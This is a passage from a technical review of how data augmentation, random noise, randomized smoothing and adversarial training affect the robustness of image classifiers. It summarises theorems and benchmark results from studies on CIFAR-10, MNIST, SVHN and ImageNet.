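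This is again because random noise moves an example mostly at right angles to any given direction. The chance that a copy moves more than t in that direction is at most exp(−dt²/2r²), so the furthest of N copies typically moves only about r√(2 ln N/d). We can slide a flat boundary towards an original example until it meets this furthest copy, and the boundary will still separate all the data. Since N appears only inside a logarithm, adding copies barely increases this distance.

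Longer noise helps much more, until it makes the classes inseparable. Theorem 5 concerns two examples at distance 2γ*. If one of them has at least 16d copies and the noise is longer than about 15√d·γ*, the copies almost certainly surround the other example, and no flat boundary can separate the classes. By Theorem 6, noise of up to a constant times √(d/ln N)·γ* almost certainly leaves the classes separable. For a million copies in 3,072 dimensions, noise seven times as long as γ* is short enough, because a typical copy moves only 7/55 of γ* towards the boundary.

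Rajput and colleagues then prove a much more favourable result, Theorem 7, for noise in this range. A flat boundary with all the copies of an example on one side must also have everything between those copies on that side. With N copies per example, where N is at least some constant times d, the region between them almost certainly contains a ball around the original, and every separating boundary satisfies

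$$\alpha\ge\frac{r}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/d)}{d}}$$

With d² copies of each example (9.4 million in 3,072 dimensions) and noise of length 6.9γ*, the formula guarantees a margin of γ*/8. The total for n examples is nd² copies, which is polynomial rather than exponential in d but still about 5 × 10¹¹ for 50,000 images.

Theorems 4 and 7 are consistent. Both guarantee a margin that is a small fraction of the noise length, but in Theorem 7 the noise is several times longer than the margin it has to protect. Choosing that length requires a rough estimate of γ*, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

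These guarantees cover every separator of the data, including the worst, but training finds a particular one. For linear classifiers, quadratic programming, a standard method, finds the boundary with margin γ* from the original examples alone. Theorem 4 therefore shows only that fitting a million noisy copies doesn't rule out a small margin, not that a network trained on them has one.

A sufficiently flexible nonlinear classifier can fit any finite set of copies and still change its label right next to an original. Rajput and colleagues therefore have to assume that whenever a small cluster of points shares a label, the classifier gives that label to everything between them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers satisfy this if the clusters are small enough compared with the gap between classes, and the guarantee from Theorem 7 carries over. Whether a trained neural network satisfies it is an empirical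 question. The theorems also do not cover crops, flips and rotations, which can change an image by a large ℓ2 distance.

### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

Augmentation also influences which of the many possible classifiers training selects. Bishop proved in 1995, in a result that Rajput and colleagues cite, that training with noise is equivalent on average to *Tikhonov regularization*, which adds to the loss a penalty on steep functions. For a linear model with squared error, noise η of standard deviation σ gives

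$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,\big(w\cdot(x+\eta)-y\big)^2=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The remaining penalty favours small weights, which also limit how far an adversary can move the output.

But the penalty is weak. If the model fits an example exactly, an adversary with a change of length ε can raise the squared error to ε²‖w‖². Random noise of the same length adds only ε²‖w‖²/d on average, which is 3,072 times less for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The noise would have to be about 55 times longer than the adversary's change to add the same error. The penalty also treats all directions alike, so any information about which changes preserve the label must come from the examples.

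*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives a newer account of how augmentation affects training. A network has reached a *flat minimum* if small shifts in its weights leave its loss unchanged. The paper's first theorem relates changes in the input to changes in the weights that have the same effect on the output. So if the loss is zero throughout a ball of altered copies around each example, it is also zero for a range of nearby weights. The second theorem is that the sharpest minimum that fits the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one that fits the original data. The third uses this to bound the error on data from a different source.

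The account assumes that augmentation can produce every image in the ball and that the average loss on these images is zero. A network that met both conditions would have essentially no adversarial examples in the ball, so the assumptions leave out the problem in Theorem 4, where a finite number of copies leaves most directions untested. The bound on new data also includes a term for how much the two sources differ, which reaches its maximum of 1 when they don't overlap. Adversarial examples almost never occur in ordinary data, so a bound on their error rate would exceed 100%.

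Yoo and Yoon found in experiments that augmentations that produce many copies near the original image tended to improve robustness consistently. One example is AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image. Yoo and Yoon measured nearness by each copy's distance from the original, but copies can all be near the original and still miss most of the 3,072 directions.

### Learning from fewer examples

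The case for augmentation is stronger when the transformations form a group, as rotations do, and the goal is ordinary accuracy. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, calculated how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate with high probability. They assume that augmentation adds every transformed copy of each training example, so it can't miss rare copies as random sampling can.

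The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the available classifiers are. The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. If k images each appear at n angles, and the classifiers can label all the rotated versions independently, the VC dimension is nk. With augmentation, one labeled image determines the label of all n of its rotated versions, so the number of examples needed depends on k instead of nk. With 360 angles, it falls by a factor of about 360. This result holds when at least one available classifier correctly labels both the natural images and all their transformed copies.

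Even then, augmentation does not make full use of the invariance, as Shao and colleagues show with a small construction. The inputs are the whole numbers from −20 to 20, excluding zero, and a number always has the same label as its negative. Every available classifier labels exactly ten positive numbers 1 and all other numbers 0, including all the negative numbers. The data contain only the ten positive numbers that the true classifier labels 0.

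A learner that applies the invariance to each new number needs no examples. For instance, it gives 7 the label 0 because −7 must have that label. A learner that uses augmentation has to pick one of the available classifiers, each of which gives label 1 to ten positive numbers. After three examples, it must choose those ten from the 17 positive numbers it has not seen, so on average it mislabels about four of the seven remaining numbers in the data. Augmentation made the classifier invariant on the training examples and their copies, but did not force it to be invariant on new inputs.

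Augmentation can also do harm when no available classifier fits the transformed copies. In another example from Shao and colleagues, the two available rules use only the sign of one coordinate, which predicts the label perfectly in natural data. Ordinary training quickly finds the right rule. Augmentation flips the sign and keeps the label, so neither rule fits the augmented data. These results measure average error on natural data rather than robustness to an adversary, but they show that knowing an invariance and training on transformed copies can have different effects.

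### Turning noise into a certificate

*Randomized smoothing* uses random noise when the classifier gives its answer as well as during training, and it offers the strongest guarantee that random noise is known to provide here. To label an image x, the method makes many noisy copies, lets an ordinary "base" classifier f label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an adversary must move x to change the result of this vote. If the winning label A has probability p_A and the runner-up B has probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer, where

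$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

To derive this, suppose an adversary moves x by δ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two overlapping clouds whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart. We know that f gives label A to a share p_A of the first cloud and want to know the smallest share it could give A in the second. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side away from the adversary's move. Along that direction the noise is a single normal variable, so a boundary that puts a share p_A of the first cloud on the A side must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The move brings the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, and A's share of the vote falls to

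$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same reasoning, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A still wins if its smallest possible share exceeds B's largest. Since Φ is an increasing function, we can compare the expressions inside it, and A wins whenever 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the bound R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. The noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph typically has a length of 27.7, about 43 times the length of the largest change it protects against. A radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 2.9/255, which is well below the usual 8/255.

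Smoothing avoids the huge numbers in Theorem 4 because it only requires estimating each label's share of the votes, not finding the rare copies on which f fails. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of samples, not the number of dimensions. The base classifier may have an adversarial example right beside x, but in the smoothed classifier the votes from other copies outnumber it.

For this estimate, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a wrong certificate below 0.1%, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on their hardware. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Raising σ extends the radius but hides the picture's content. In these 2019 experiments, the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With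 σ = 1, accuracy without an attack fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described smoothing as the state-of-the-art way to certify robustness to ℓ2 changes.

The guarantee comes from the voting procedure, so the theorem holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. But a network trained only on ordinary images may mislabel images this noisy, and then the vote is of little use. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers with Gaussian augmentation to make the votes accurate.

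### Bounding the slope directly

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the measure of steepness in the universal law of robustness, can also provide a certificate without random noise. If the gap between the network's highest score and the runner-up is m, and this gap has Lipschitz constant L, no change to the input shorter than m/L can alter the label.

A designer can bound L by multiplying the constants of the layers, since each layer can only stretch the changes it receives. This bound may be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no change to a real input is doubled by all ten. Some designers therefore restrict each layer during training, for example to a constant of 1, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. Cohen and colleagues judged in 2019 that global Lipschitz bounds tended to be very loose on expressive networks.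 The strongest method they compared with smoothing was a different kind of certificate, by Wong and colleagues (2018). When both methods used the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

The two approaches are mathematically close because smoothing also creates a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note a later proof that if p is the smoothed probability of a label, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example with σ = 0.5, that is at most 2 per unit, so the input must move at least 0.64 before Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall from 1.28 to 0, where A no longer has a majority.

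Both kinds of classifier have behavioural invariance inside the certified ball, but it is less clear that they learned it. In smoothing, the designer chooses the noise, and the vote limits how fast the answer can change. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the restriction on the layers sets this limit. Training contributes the correct labels and a large enough gap between classes, and the certificate is useless without them.

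Neither certificate requires representational invariance. The base classifier's activations can vary from one noisy copy to the next, and a Lipschitz bound only limits how fast activations change. Neither method contains a model of variation either, since the certified region is a ball that extends equally in all directions, whatever the image shows. Cohen and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing can't certify any larger region containing this ball if we know only the vote probabilities. So a network can have certified robustness in a small ℓ2 ball without learning which particular changes are harmless. It still has to learn to classify noisy images well, or to separate the classes without its outputs changing too steeply, and either is demanding.

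### Random changes without a certificate

Many proposed defences apply a random change, such as a rotation or a rescaling, to each image before the network processes it, in the hope that an attacker can't plan for the change. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that such defences protect less as the network becomes more invariant to the random changes. If the network gives an image the same label whether or not it is rotated, rotating it first doesn't hinder an attacker.

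They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier assigns each number to a class by its sign. The defence adds a random shift with a mean of 1. The table gives the results of their formulas for a shift with a standard deviation of 1 and an adversary who can move each number by 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
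|---|---|---|---|
| No random shift | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which is highest when the classifier has not adapted to the shift. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy and remove the apparent protection. The shift never improves the last column, which matches the usual definition of robust accuracy, because the defended classifier already misclassifies many inputs without an attack.

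Gao and colleagues found the same thing with real images when they tested BaRT, a defence that combines several random transformations, on a ten-class part of ImageNet. After they trained the network further on transformed images, its accuracy rose above 90%, but the success rate of attacks also rose to nearly 100%. A simpler defence, which rotated each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees, failed on every image under an ordinary 50-step gradient attack. The networks had learned to ignore these transformations but were still vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels.

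Attacks on networks defended by Gaussian noise also became more successful after such training. This doesn't contradict the certificate for randomized smoothing, which Gao and colleagues accept, because their attacks could change an image by more than the certified radius. They allowed ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of about 12 in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. That is four times the largest radius in Cohen's ImageNet results.

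## Training on random changes compared with worst-case changes

### A control with random noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether random changes can replace adversarial ones in training. They attacked MNIST digits with the *fast gradient sign method*, a single large step of the gradient search described earlier. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it moves each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raises the loss. An ordinarily trained network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, and an adversarially trained one mislabelled 17.9%.

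For comparison, they trained two more networks on digits with random noise. For the first, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by exactly 0.25, and the network mislabelled 86.2% of the attacked digits. For the second, they changed each pixel value by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, and the network mislabelled 90.4%, slightly more than the network with no protection.

The 86.2% result is more informative because that noise changed every pixel by as much as the attack did, and only the pattern of increases and decreases differed. As the earlier theory predicts, a random pattern seldom gives the network a hard example to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search among the noisy copies for those the network still gets wrong.

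The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, and the many-step searches in use today would probably find more errors. The network was also still confident when it was wrong, giving its incorrect answers an average probability of 81.4%. But testing with a stronger attack would not make random noise look better, because the noise-trained networks already failed against the one-step attack.

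### Rotations and shifts

Noise on an MNIST digit has 784 independent values, one for each pixel. Rotating and shifting an image takes only three: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Training on random changes should work much better for rotations and shifts, since a few hundred draws can cover most of the possibilities.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 in ImageNet. Their strongest attack, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. An image counted as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They compared standard training with random augmentation over the same range and with "worst-of-10" training, which trains on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. They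 also trained with both methods over a wider range, up to 40 degrees and 13%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without random crops | – | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
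| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 1.2 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| Random augmentation | 95.8 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 97.0 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 33.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.9 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 50.2 |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. The augmented CIFAR-10 network labelled 90.9% of randomly transformed images correctly, but it mislabelled 41.1% of images at one or more points of the grid. On average, these images failed on less than a quarter of their transformations, so average accuracy on random changes does not show how many images have failures. Worst-of-10 training, which looks for such failures, raised worst-case accuracy by another 10 points.

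On ImageNet, augmentation taught the network some invariance but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 percentage points, so grid accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Of the photographs that each network labelled correctly when unaltered, 41% were still labelled correctly throughout the grid search with standard training, 50% with augmentation and 69% with worst-of-10 training. Worst-of-10 training did not lower accuracy on unaltered photographs.

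Worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long as standard training, according to Engstrom and colleagues. Each step needs ten forward passes through the network to find the worst copy and one backward pass to adjust the weights, while standard training needs one of each.

They also tried a method that leaves training unchanged. The network labels several randomly transformed copies of an input and returns the most common answer, much as randomized smoothing does with noise. For the CIFAR-10 network with wider augmentation, this voting raised grid accuracy from 61.7% to 76.5%, more than worst-of-10 training achieved without voting. Combining voting with worst-of-10 training gave 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. Voting works when a network fails on a few transformations but succeeds on nearby ones. It can reduce accuracy when the network has learned little invariance, as it did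 for the standard MNIST network, which fell from 26.0% to 18.8%. It also multiplies the computation for every prediction by the number of copies.

The row for ℓ∞ training shows how little robustness in an ε-ball can help with other harmless changes. On MNIST, such training lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Most of this drop came from shifts, since accuracy against shifts alone fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy against rotations alone hardly changed. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

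Even the invariance that augmentation taught was narrow. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, whose colour makes no difference to what the picture shows to a person. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled these corners with black. When they used a reflection of the picture instead, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with black corners fell from 59.9% to 40.6% under the grid search. A network trained with reflected corners scored 54.0% on reflected corners and 41.5% on black ones.

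### Penalizing changed outputs

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with the same 775-point grid, then added the penalty on changed outputs described earlier. For an image x with an altered copy x′, training minimizes

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

Here D measures how far apart the network's two outputs are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The figures below are percentages, averaged over five training runs. In the rows with a penalty, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

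| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random augmentation with penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Equivariant network, random augmentation | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

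With worst-of-10 training, the penalty cut the share of CIFAR-10 images that failed somewhere on the grid from 28.8% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 22%. On SVHN the relative reduction was 24%. The penalty helped random augmentation even more. Random augmentation with the penalty did slightly better than worst-of-10 training without it, and took a fraction of the computation. Much of the weakness of random augmentation in this setting therefore came from its loss function, which has no term comparing the outputs for an image and its copy.

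These scores may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images. However, they report that a wide range of values of λ worked better than training without the penalty. When they checked some of the networks on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, accuracy fell only a little.

The penalized networks also matched or beat the equivariant networks in the comparison. This is a limited test of built-in invariance, because the equivariant network on CIFAR-10 builds in quarter-turns and reflections but not the small rotations in the attack. Without random rotations in training, it scored only 16.9% on the grid.

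### Why invariance to rotation need not cost accuracy

Adversarial training in ε-balls often makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 80.2% on these images, compared with 92.6% for the standard network. Yang and colleagues prove that worst-case training on rotations does not reduce this accuracy if data are unlimited and two conditions hold. First, the images must fall into separate sets, each containing one picture at a range of angles. Second, all versions in a set must have the same probability of each label, such as "cat".

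Under these conditions, some classifier f\* has the lowest possible loss on ordinary images and gives the same output throughout each set, because nothing is gained by treating the versions differently. For f\*, the worst version in a set is no worse than any other, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss. For any other classifier f, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss. Putting these facts together gives

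$$L_{\text{worst}}(f)\;\ge\;L_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\;\ge\;L_{\text{ordinary}}(f^*)\;=\;L_{\text{worst}}(f^*)$$

So f\* has both the lowest ordinary loss and the lowest worst-case loss. If some other f has the same worst-case loss, all the inequalities become equalities, so f also has the lowest ordinary loss.

The argument fails for ε-balls because the balls overlap and a change inside a ball can remove useful evidence. Suppose a texture fainter than ε appears in 90% of cat photographs and 10% of dog photographs. An ordinary classifier becomes more accurate by using the texture, but an adversary can add or erase it, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and loses that accuracy. This loss remains even with unlimited data in the theoretical ℓ∞ examples that Yang and colleagues discuss.

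Their theorem also covers ordinary training. If natural data already contain every version in each set, then every classifier with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant. SVHN comes close to this condition because its house numbers appear at many tilts. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10. Yet the standard SVHN network scored only 18.9% on the grid, so the natural tilts in a finite dataset were far from enough to teach the invariance.

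### Physical transformations where random augmentation was enough

*Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about random augmentation. It tests 24 transformations, including rotation, random noise, blurring, brightness changes and simulated fog. For each image, the attack tries 50 random settings of a single transformation and keeps the worst.

On a ten-class part of ImageNet, training with one random rotation per image raised accuracy under the rotation attack from 50% to 82.7%. Across all the transformations, training on the one used in the attack raised accuracy under that attack by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Sehwag and colleagues report that worst-of-10 training gave similar accuracy but took six times as much computation. On the full ImageNet, they trained one network on random choices among all 24 transformations. Its average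 accuracy under the attacks was 50.0%, compared with 21.4% for a network trained without augmentation. On unaltered photographs, its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 68.4% for the other network.

The results may disagree because the Microsoft attack was weaker. If 1% of the possible settings fool a network, 50 random draws miss all of them about 61% of the time, while 775 draws almost never do. In Engstrom and colleagues' measurements, worst-of-10 training beat augmentation by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on ImageNet under a single random transformation, but by 10.3 and 19.9 points under the stronger grid search. An attack with 50 draws falls between these two and would hide part of the difference.

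Random changes also come closer to worst-case ones when there are fewer free parameters. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search on CIFAR-10, the lead of worst-of-10 training over random training shrank from 10.3 points to 5.5 when the search used only rotations and to 4.0 when it used only shifts. Many of the Microsoft attacks had only one or a few parameters. With rotation alone, 50 random draws over a range of 60 degrees are about 1.2 degrees apart on average, so they search almost as thoroughly as a grid with steps of 2 degrees. Random training covers such a small range well for the same reason.

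These two factors do not explain everything. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training still led by 13.8 points against rotations alone. Part of this lead comes from the augmented network's poor ordinary accuracy in that study, a problem Sehwag and colleagues did not have. The studies also used different baselines. The Microsoft baseline had no augmentation, whereas standard ImageNet training in the other study already included random crops. Without the crops, grid accuracy was 16.5%, and training with random rotations and shifts gave roughly twice that. Finally, the Microsoft comparison with worst-of-10 training used only the ten-class images.

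Noise behaves very differently from rotation when an adversary can choose every pixel. Several of the 24 transformations add random noise, but a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values to change, so picking the worst of 50 noisy copies tests almost none of the possible changes. Sehwag and colleagues also tested adversarially chosen ℓ∞ changes of at most 2/255 on the ten-class images. The network trained on all the physical transformations got every image wrong. Adding ℓ∞ adversarial examples to its training raised its accuracy to 64% and reduced its robustness to the physical transformations by only 1% to 5%. Goodfellow's result for digits therefore also holds for photographs.

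### Interference between random changes

Cho and Chunara (2025) argue in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* that random augmentation can also undo some of what a network learns, because two very different alterations of the same image can push its weights in opposite directions. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees, trained it further on digits at a second angle, and then tested it on the first. It scored 92.1% when the angles were 30 degrees apart, 62.4% at 50 degrees apart, and 25.2% at 90. Over the full range, the share of weights that the two sets of digits pushed in opposite directions rose from 26% to 34%.

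This experiment trained the network on one angle at a time. Ordinary augmentation mixes the angles throughout training, so the network has little time to forget one before it returns. The experiment shows that interference can happen, but not how much occurs under ordinary augmentation.

Cho and Chunara also tested two remedies on benchmarks in which a network trains on images from one source and must label images from others, such as paintings and sketches. Replaying stored copies from earlier in training, the direct cure for forgetting, raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 52.2% on one benchmark and from 71.8% to 73.7% on another. Averaging the fastest-changing weights with their earlier values reached 58.4% and 78.9%, so averaging may help for reasons other than preventing forgetting. Neither test involved an adversary, so interference is only a possible cause of the gap between random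 and worst-case training.

### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Researchers who want robustness in an ε-ball now often use both kinds of training. They add augmented or generated images to the training set, and then let an adversary alter each image. One reason they need more variety is *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack on new images starts to fall during adversarial training, although the training loss keeps falling and accuracy on unaltered images stays steady. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) credit Rice and colleagues (2020) with this finding in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

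One remedy is stronger augmentation. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. Their network, which was also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10, reached a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255 on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The entry by Rice and colleagues scored 53.4%, and the original network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%. The networks also differ in size and training data, so these gaps don't measure the effect of augmentation alone.

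Generated images have since become the main source of variety. They come from *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove random noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new images. According to Huang and colleagues, the leading method needs no additional real images to train the diffusion model. The quality of the generated images seems to matter as well as their number. In RobustBench's results for the same network design, WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.7% with 1 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached 63.4% with 100 million, and Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 67.3% with 20 million from a better diffusion model.

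In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a series of small patches, and varied only the share of generated images. The training data were real CIFAR-10 images, images from a pool of 50 million generated ones, or a mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent under a 40-step gradient attack.

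| Share of generated images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

The 17-point gain is probably larger than other designs would show, because transformers need a lot of data and Wu and colleagues did not limit overfitting by stopping training early. Still, a network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture.

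A generated cat has its own pose, fur and background, which no rotation or noise could produce from an existing photograph. Such images give a network a larger sample to generalize from. All of these networks also trained on worst-case changes to the images, so generated images have not replaced adversarial training. RobustBench's reference network, which had only standard training, labels 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack.

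Learning to remove random noise gives some robustness by itself. Huang and colleagues froze a diffusion model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. This classifier was more robust to small attacks than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive with robust networks. Robust accuracy improved further when they trained a classifier adversarially and also trained its activations to resemble the diffusion model's.

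In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 was 73.7%, achieved by a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues. That network had trained on 300 million generated images and labelled 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. Wu and colleagues report 75.0% for their largest transformer, with 95.8% on unaltered images, but that network was not on the list. A better attack can eliminate such small leads. Another RobustBench entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design.

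The usual limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half the limit on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two are not comparable. The strongest networks on ImageNet also rely on adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took most of its robust classifiers from the top 24 on the ImageNet leaderboard in February 2025, which included large networks of two recent designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. Huang and colleagues found that using 4 million images generated by diffusion models improved robustness on ImageNet too.

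*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with more data and larger networks, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images. That figure is an extrapolation, since no network on the leaderboard has come close to 90%.

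## Whether learned invariance carries over to new changes

Most of the networks in the previous section were tested on the same kind of change they were trained on. A network that had learned in general which variations are irrelevant should also handle changes, images and classes that were missing from its training.

### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed bounds, to every pixel value. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, from scratch on pictures with a single kind of distortion.

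These specialized networks did much better than people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa.

More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on eight kinds of picture, leaving out only one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of noise, because the pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had their contrast reduced to 30%.

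People generalize to new distortions much better than networks do. In 82,880 trials, Geirhos and colleagues showed volunteers distorted pictures for a fifth of a second each and compared their answers with those of three networks trained on ordinary photographs. The volunteers were more accurate on every distortion except minor changes of colour. They had seen rain, snow and dim light all their lives, but had surely never seen many of the artificial distortions in the experiment.

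Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported more hopeful results for noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise helped the network handle many corruptions it had not seen. It matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs spoiled by 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and artificial weather. Letting an adversary choose the noise distribution during training improved the results further.

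### Resemblance between training and test changes

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentation helps mainly with changes that resemble it, which would make these results compatible. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on several sets of augmentations, none of which included motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifts made the networks much better at labelling motion-blurred pictures, while colour changes made no difference. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

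To measure resemblance, they took a network trained only with default augmentation and recorded how an alteration t shifts the activations of its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 pictures. Call this average shift f(t). The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average shift to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme:

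$$d=\min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here a is one of the sampled alterations and c is a random version of the corruption. They use the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) with motion blur in training, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 schemes, all the possible combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, schemes closer to the corruption tended to produce lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6; brightness was one of the exceptions.

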